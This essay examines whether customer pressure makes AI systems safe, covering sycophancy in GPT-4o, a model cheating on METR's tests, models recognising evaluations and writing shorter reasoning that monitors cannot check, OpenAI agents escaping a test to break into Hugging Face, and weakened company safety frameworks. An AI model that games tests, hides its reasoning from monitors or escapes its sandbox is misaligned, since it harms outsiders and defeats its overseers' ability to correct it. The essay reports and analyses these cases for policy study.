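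Aviation safety depends even more on people other than customers. Regulators approve aircraft designs, license pilots and set maintenance rules. Accident investigators publish the causes of crashes, so airlines can learn from each other's mistakes. In the United States, investigators work for a separate agency from the regulator, so they can criticise it freely. Airlines and manufacturers also have to compensate victims, and the losses from an ordinary crash are small enough for insurers to cover.

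Passengers' choices seem to have had a smaller direct effect on airline safety. Airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals, and few passengers could check the claim. But passengers fly less when they think flying in general is dangerous, which gives the whole industry a reason to accept strict rules. So customers may have made aviation safer mainly by making regulation good for business. None of the studies above measures how much each group contributed.

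Anyone who uses aviation to show that markets produce safety therefore credits customers with much that regulators and investigators did. The comparison supports a different version of Zuckerberg's argument, in which companies that need the public's trust accept outside rules to get it. OpenAI's September 2026 call for mandatory national rules may be an early sign of this, though a company can have other reasons to ask for rules.

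### Learning from accidents

Flying became safe partly because people found out why planes crashed. If each crash leads to a repair or a new rule that removes a tenth of the remaining danger, about 12% of the original danger is left after 20 crashes. The crashes are terrible for the people on board, but the airlines, the investigators and the rest of the public survive to apply the lessons.

An AI catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from it and build safer systems, because the first serious failure could end human control over AI. A lesser catastrophe could still kill many people before anyone understood its cause. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX for more than four months after the first crash, while officials were still investigating, and the second crash killed 157 people.

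Frequent use also lets an industry measure how safe it is. If a type of airliner completes ten million flights without a fatal crash, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below about one in three million flights. By the same standard, ten years without an AI catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of up to 26% a year, assuming the risk stayed constant. Each new model may be more dangerous than the last, so the record might be an even poorer guide to the following year's risk.

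One reply is that AI also produces many small failures that developers can learn from. Chatbots give false answers, coding agents delete files, and these systems have so many users that even rare faults soon show up. A developer can then correct the model for everyone at once, whereas an airline has to repair each plane. Developers can also provoke failures deliberately by asking a model to do something dangerous in a closed test environment.

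Some of these failures are quite serious. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, the event resembled what aviation calls an incident, a dangerous event that stops short of disaster. Airlines learn from incidents as well as crashes. A worn part that forces one plane to land early could cause another to crash, so replacing it on every plane helps prevent both kinds of event. Similarly, closing the security hole that let one group of agents out may stop a more capable group later.

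The reply is strong where small and large failures have the same cause, but much weaker for a system that hides its aims, because such a system might produce no small failures of the relevant kind. Training could make matters worse. If developers correct a model each time they catch it misbehaving, they may remove the tendency, or they may only teach the model to avoid being caught. Its test results would look the same in both cases. Volkswagen's cars also did well in the laboratory, and people exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. That test costs little and endangers nobody, but the equivalent test for an AI system powerful enough to escape human control may require creating the situation that developers most need to avoid.

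Someone also has to investigate the small failures and tell the rest of the industry. A developer has a commercial reason to study faults that annoy its customers, but less reason to publish what it learns, since that would help its rivals and might invite lawsuits. Aviation overcame this problem by giving the job to independent investigators. AI companies could do the same, and they would learn much more from their many small failures.

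Even then, learning takes time. A type of airliner stays in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects passengers for years. AI companies release new models every few months, and a lesson from one model may not apply to a much more capable successor. People who rely on small failures to make AI safe therefore have some reason to want slower progress, because investigators would have more time to find the cause of a failure before companies built the next system.

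## What customer pressure has fixed in deployed AI, and what it has missed

AI developers have learned a lot from small failures that customers could see. Early on, for example, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 often ignored what people asked for. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word on web pages, so when someone requested a story about a time-travelling frog, it replied with ideas for other stories. Customers wanted a model that followed instructions, and OpenAI found a cheap way to provide one.

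### Training a model on what people prefer

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and collected requests, mostly from OpenAI's customers. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to some of the requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
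2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A second model learned from these rankings to give any answer a score.
3. The first model answered more requests, and training pushed it towards answers with high scores.

The scores predict which of two answers a contractor would choose:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a contractor prefers A. With a three-point lead, the chance is 95%. The third step also penalized the model for drifting too far from the answers it had learned to imitate, because a model trained only to get high scores can find answers that score well without being good.

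Ouyang and colleagues then compared the models on requests from customers whose data they had not used in training. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given some examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to GPT-3. InstructGPT was also more truthful. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information the user supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

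All this took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for what their customers wanted, more alignment work was better value than a larger model. The new training made the model worse at several standard tests, a loss known as an alignment tax, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data recovered most of it. They thought the low tax mattered because companies might not adopt a method with a high one.

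InstructGPT is therefore very good evidence for the market argument's first two premises. It also partly supports the third, that the work carries over. More than 96% of the training data was in English, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code. Ouyang and colleagues showed this with selected examples rather than measurements. They also acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

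The benefits for people other than the user were less clear. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more when asked to be toxic. One would expect this from a model that follows instructions better, but it can hurt the people a user wants to insult. During training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. They had at one point asked contractors to judge whether answers might cause harm, but stopped because this required too much guesswork about how people would use the answers.

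Training on human ratings also gave InstructGPT some bad habits. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues had told the contractors who rated answers to reward humility, and suspected that this led them to reward too much hedging. Three years later, a similar problem affected a product with 500 million weekly users.

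### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The new version flattered people and also encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT celebrated hunger in response.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up and penalise it for those marked with a thumbs-down. It had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

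Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. The automatic test results also looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

It took only a few days to find out that this was a mistake:

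| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Defenders of the market can fairly point out how quickly OpenAI withdrew the product after users complained, without waiting for a court or a regulator. But users' ratings had also helped cause the fault, and their approval in the trial persuaded OpenAI to release the product.

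These reactions are easier to reconcile if people judge a single answer differently from a product they use every day. A compliment is pleasant at first but may become irritating or worrying with repetition. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with faults users come to dislike, but less with flattery they continue to enjoy. The experiments described earlier suggest that ordinary chatbots still take their users' side more often than not.

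Ryan Lowe, who helped lead the InstructGPT project and has since left OpenAI, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong," he wrote in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI did not go that far, but part of its remedy was to rely less on what customers seemed to want. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users in a trial liked it.

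### A model that cheated on its tests

Some faults have lasted much longer. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR could not produce a reliable figure because the model cheated so often. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, although it thinks the wording of the tasks can affect the rate. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating:

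| How METR treated attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheats has a drawback. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes the data for several of the longest tasks, so the middle estimate could be anything from less than two days' work to more than five years'. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares METR's position to that of someone whose scales show 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

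METR concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The model cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and told METR about other incidents, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to hide them.

Customers have good reason to dislike cheating, because they are paying for software that works and code can pass the tests without working. But a customer may not find out for months, and by then it may be hard to tell whether the model cheated or made a mistake. A buyer comparing models beforehand would have learned little from METR's estimates, except that this model cheated a lot. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review didn't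 change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

### When a model can recognise a test

Cheating makes it hard to measure what a model can do. If a model recognises that it is being tested, it may also be hard to predict how it will behave at other times.

Suppose a buyer thinks a model is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The trustworthy kind never misbehaves. The untrustworthy kind misbehaves in 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. The buyer then sees the model pass 20 tests:

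| Share of tests an untrustworthy model recognises | Chance that it passes all 20 | Chance that the buyer's model is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Half | 12% | 11% |
| 95% | 82% | 45% |

In the last case, the buyer has learned almost nothing. A developer that spends heavily on making its model trustworthy can't prove it to buyers, so it can't charge more than a developer that spends nothing. The developer also has trouble telling whether its safety work has succeeded, which would be a problem even for a company that cared only about safety.

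Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another way to check the models' behavior. The reasoning may show that a model took a forbidden shortcut even when its answer looks fine. Customers mostly depend on developers to look for this evidence, and developers lose much of it if the reasoning becomes shorter or leaves out the relevant steps.

### Better results and weaker evidence

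OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the new model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a much longer account of the tests, reports large improvements:

| What the model did in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety check that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
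| Tried to get round a warning or a restriction on access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy outside its assigned task | 55% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in simulated office work | 8% | 3% |

OpenAI designed these tests to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. The office results are for models with the safety instructions that users get by default. If the market argument is right, we should expect improvements like these, because no company wants an assistant that spends its money without asking.

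The decoy test is more relevant to the argument that commercial safety work carries over. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in many kinds of training task, but says it did not train Astra specifically for this test. If the result is genuine, teaching a model not to cheat customers may also make it less likely to attack outsiders.

Other results suggest that Astra's better behaviour may not be entirely genuine. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also had fewer cases of serious misbehaviour, 34 compared with 73. In tasks where neither model showed signs of suspecting a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases.

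That last comparison is the best evidence that Astra's improvement isn't limited to tasks it suspects are tests. But OpenAI detects suspicion by reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra's is often shorter than its predecessor's and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. If Astra sometimes recognised a test without writing so, OpenAI would have counted that task as one where the model suspected nothing.

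OpenAI's case for releasing Astra is partly circular for the same reason. The company says better results on alignment tests make it confident in deploying a model that is harder to monitor, but how far those tests can be trusted depends partly on monitoring. OpenAI says it will not let its models become harder to monitor beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that they are aligned. It has also begun to monitor customers' use of Astra wherever the model can use tools, which takes considerable computing power.

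This is also the situation METR had said would worry it. Less than three months after METR's evaluation, OpenAI had a model with far fewer visible faults. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* likewise questions whether some of the better behaviour is good news or a warning sign. Taken too far, this doubt would mean no model could pass, because good and bad results would both count against it. It is more useful to look for evidence that is harder for a model to fake, such as measurements of what happens inside it, which OpenAI says it is investigating.

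### Whether the testers could tell if Astra was safe

Rodriguez (2026), host of the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the stronger claim that OpenAI released Astra after the people who tested it had warned the company that they could not judge its safety. The system card supports this for only one outside group, and in weaker words.

That group was Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. It found low rates of misbehaviour in a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because it had only three days with the model and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Astra did so in 41% of samples at a high level of reasoning effort and 51%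 at the highest.

Apollo said its own tests couldn't settle whether Astra was aligned. It did not say that the model was unsafe, or that no one could tell. Rodriguez's figure of "around half the time" matches Apollo's result at the highest effort, but OpenAI's simulation of coding work gave a much lower rate.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reached more definite conclusions. When it gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation without saying whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. The institute found no sabotage when Astra helped with simulated AI safety research. It too was unsure how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was fake affected the results.

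More importantly, Rodriguez is right that OpenAI released Astra even though Apollo, an outside tester, had found the good results from its own tests uninformative. A customer would have had to read a long technical document to learn this. OpenAI's shorter safety overview, published the same day, leaves out Apollo's verdict and any figures for how often Astra recognised that it was being tested. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of what its alignment tests could not establish.

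### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before the release of Astra, to find answers to a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with the AI models it hosts for the public, but was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer's data. The agents also used a few accounts belonging to people on other services.

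OpenAI's own customers had little to complain about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the events affected neither their data nor the products they used. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI had built for research and never meant to sell, so no customer could have rejected it. (GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, played a smaller part.)

Customers might still have helped indirectly, because they care about the fault that caused the incident. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded cheating, and that cheating had become more common during the run. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed the test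 would also check how they had got them. They continued the attack for days without gaining anything.

If customers' complaints about cheating had led OpenAI to fix it sooner, Hugging Face might have been spared harm. This is the most plausible argument that market pressure can protect third parties. But customers complain about cheating they find in products, and this cheating grew worse during training, where they couldn't see it.

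Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face had already stopped the activity by the time OpenAI got in touch. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

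The agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages on 12 May, and one of OpenAI's teams saw some of this activity later that month. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. More than two months passed between the first message and the alarm, whereas OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update four days after releasing it. The two faults are very different, and a hidden one naturally takes longer to find, which is why customers are a poor defence against it.

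OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and June fell outside that period, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of how it missed them.

### Whether customers left

Good evidence on whether customers left OpenAI over the incident is hard to find. The company's reported revenue has grown since then, but the figures are unaudited, and revenue could have grown even if the incident drove some customers away, because OpenAI was also releasing better models and selling to new buyers. Some businesses may have wanted to leave but had contracts to honour or software to rewrite first.

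A proper answer would need cancellation rates from before and after the incident, ideally compared with those of a similar developer that had no incident. Such a developer may be hard to find, since models from Anthropic, OpenAI's best-known rival, also breached outside organisations in 2026. Customers can punish a company for a fault only if a competitor has done better, and a customer who left OpenAI for Anthropic over the incident would not obviously have found a safer supplier.

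OpenAI nevertheless tightened the isolation of its tests, spent more on monitoring and delayed some of its training after the incident. It acknowledged that the stricter controls would slow its research. It may have feared losing customers later, but it may equally have feared lawsuits, regulation or a worse accident. OpenAI made these changes only after another company had discovered the break-in.

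## How companies' safety commitments changed under competition

Costly controls, like those OpenAI adopted after the break-in at Hugging Face, are harder to keep when rivals have weaker ones. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten theirs to account for less careful rivals.

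### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

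On 15 April 2025 it announced an exception. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The full document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows this only if OpenAI:

- has rigorously confirmed what the rival did
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
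- acknowledges the change publicly
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to show this.

This clause makes some sense, because if a rival's model already explains how to make a known biological weapon, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same request. But the last condition, that OpenAI remain more protective than the rival, still lets it weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. If every developer adopted such a clause, weak safeguards at the least careful one could lead all the others to weaken theirs.

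Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. OpenAI may not have used the clause, and it has promised to say so if it does, so outsiders should be able to tell.

The 2025 framework also contains a conditional pause. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that level for hacking. It then announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, so the rewriting does not in itself break a promise. But the framework binds OpenAI only weakly if the company can rewrite a rule just as it starts to apply.

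### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Perhaps its most notable feature, described in Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, was a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build them outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The commitment did not depend on what rivals did. As late as March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

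Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, listed in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). These situations mostly involve "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

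| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To be at least as safe as those competitors, and to delay until it is |
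| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has a highly capable model and weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

The appendix doesn't list the last situation, but none of the promises to delay covers it, and it is the one in which a race is most dangerous. Anthropic has, in effect, replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to pause on a condition that is hard to meet. If Anthropic had four such competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of being careful enough, all four would qualify only 41% of the time.

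Anthropic says the change was "driven by a collective action problem". If it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is almost exactly the counterargument's last premise, and it comes from a company that has made safety central to its reputation. But Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise because it expected to face less careful rivals, not because any had already forced it to choose.

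Anthropic (2026) gives three other reasons in its announcement:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available.
- **Politics.** Governments had come to care more about competitiveness, and federal action on safety had gained little ground.
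- **Feasibility.** One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily. It says that would have undermined the policy's spirit.

The critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is less forgiving, describing the company as basically giving up on hard commitments and complaining that it had already changed some requirements when they were inconvenient. One earlier change may fit that complaint. In May 2025, the month it activated stricter safeguards for some models, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision, which widened the group of insiders its security did not have to stop. The rule had explicitly excluded only highly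 sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state.

The old promise was also weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

Version 3.0 adds some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. Outside experts must review any report that covers highly capable models and leaves out important information.

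Later versions have changed the balance only slightly. According to the policy's version history, an April 2026 update clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but did not require it to. Another update let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the appendix on competitors.

### What happened to 710 commitments

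OpenAI and Anthropic might be unusual. To find out how common such changes are, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that have published one. Seven of them had at least two versions to compare: Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, Microsoft, the Korean company Naver, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions as follows:

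1. List every sentence in the older version that commits the company to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".
2. Find the matching passage in the newer version, and list any commitments that are new.
3. Decide whether each change is material. A change from "will" to "may" is material, and so is a change to what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Mere rewording is not.
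4. Code each material change as a weakening, a strengthening, a removal, a move to another document or an addition.
5. Read the company's own account of the revision, such as a change log or a blog post, to see whether it tells readers about the change.

The exercise produced 710 commitments, of which 173 were new. Of the roughly 540 older ones, about 230 stayed materially the same. Another 230 became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, and 77 became stronger. (Zhu's text puts the last figure at 76.)

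| Developer | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes disclosed | Partly disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 48 | 63 | 63 | 39 |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 17 | 19 | 22 | 21 | 16 |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
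| xAI | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published | | |
| All seven | 230 | 77 | 173 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

Zhu reports that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. The 75% includes 54 changes that strengthened commitments in some ways and weakened them in others, but the share is still 70% without them.

The balance looks better if additions count as improvements, with about 250 changes strengthening the frameworks and 230 weakening them. These totals don't measure how much the changes matter, since a lost promise to pause training counts no more than Microsoft's decision to discuss its framework every twelve months instead of every six. Anthropic's large total also partly reflects how much it had promised and how thoroughly it rewrote its policy.

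Some of the individual changes are more telling than the totals:

- In 2024 Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its account of the revision did not mention this. A narrower promise to pause training until security was adequate survived until 2026.
- In 2025 OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. A clause that leaves outside testing largely to OpenAI's discretion took its place, and the change log did not mention the difference.
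- Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by AI making AI research go, for example, twice as fast. In 2025 it removed the number, while its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
- In 2026 Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It disclosed this plainly.

Six of the seven companies published some account of their revisions. In these accounts, they fully disclosed 36% of the material changes and omitted 30%. They described the other 34% only vaguely, as when a company said it had adjusted a group of rules without saying in which direction.

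Companies failed to fully disclose changes that weakened their safety commitments in 70% of cases, compared with 52% for changes that strengthened them. If a vague mention counts as disclosure, the figures fall to 33% and 30%. So companies seem to have been vaguer about weakening their commitments, but not much more likely to leave those changes out. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write change logs may be more eager to describe what they added.

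For most revisions, though not version 3.0, Anthropic also publishes a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu therefore left five of Anthropic's smaller revisions out of the main count. Zhu traced one of these separately and found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's prose accounts fully disclosed only three.

The weakest part of the study is the coding. Claude, Anthropic's own model, coded all 710 commitments first, and Zhu then decided the doubtful cases. No other person coded them independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50, and their codes matched Zhu's well on whether commitments had become weaker or stronger. They matched less well on disclosure, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The finding that most changes to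 existing commitments weakened them therefore looks fairly secure, but the exact disclosure rates look uncertain.

An earlier study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), found that xAI and Google DeepMind had also made some commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. For instance, xAI had weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

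### Staff, computing power and testing time

A company can keep a safety commitment on paper while giving too few resources to the people who carry it out. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but as one of the team's leaders he was in a good position to know how OpenAI had treated its work.

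Testing time may also have shrunk. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's April 2025 framework offers a partial explanation. The company was releasing better models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them. Automation can make a short test as informative as an older, longer one, but it does little to help an outside group such as Apollo Research, which had only three days with Astra.

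Some safety spending has gone up. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% more computing power and is now mandatory for its most capable training runs. On the same chips, a ten-week run would take about twelve weeks. That is a considerable alignment tax for a company in a race, although the figure is OpenAI's own and the company accepted it only after a serious accident. Anthropic also reports that it implemented its 2025 safeguards at a reasonable cost, but gives no figure.

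Comparable figures for safety staff are hard to find and would be hard to interpret. One company might count everyone who trains a chatbot to follow instructions, while another might count only people who study catastrophic risk. The first company's safety team could grow because the company had more customers, even if it did no more work on catastrophic risk.

### What rivals copied from each other

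Anthropic had hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies tried to match each other's safeguards. This partly happened. OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. Anthropic takes some credit for this, but OpenAI's 2025 framework is better evidence that the companies influenced each other, because a company has little reason to credit its rivals. In the footnotes, OpenAI acknowledges that two of its required reports parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

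Governments, as well as competition, influenced companies' safety policies. The British government was already calling for such policies in 2023, and a summit in Seoul in 2024 led more companies to publish them. California, New York and the European Union have since required the largest developers to have some kind of safety framework. One company's voluntary policy may therefore have helped to create a legal duty for its rivals, a much better result than the simplest race models predict.

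Exceptions have also spread between companies. OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April 2025. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version let the company consider how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models, and Anthropic's appendix followed in February 2026. Each new exception makes the next one easier to defend, though nobody has shown that these companies copied each other.

### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

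Two pledges from September 2026 suggest that rivals can also move toward safety together. When Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development on 12 September, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would examine its work from within the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The news agency ANI (2026) reported both pledges in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

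Anthropic was the first to pledge access for outside evaluators, acting alone, and its main rival followed almost at once. In a pure race, the rival would have taken the chance to get ahead. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, and the pledges commit the companies to nothing more than access. Their value will depend on whether evaluators can see unreleased models, whether they can publish unfavourable findings without the company's permission, and whether anyone has to act on those findings. If evaluators had been inside OpenAI in May 2026, they might have recognised the agents' unauthorised messages as a warning, but they would not necessarily have been able to stop the test.

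On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord calls for companies to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

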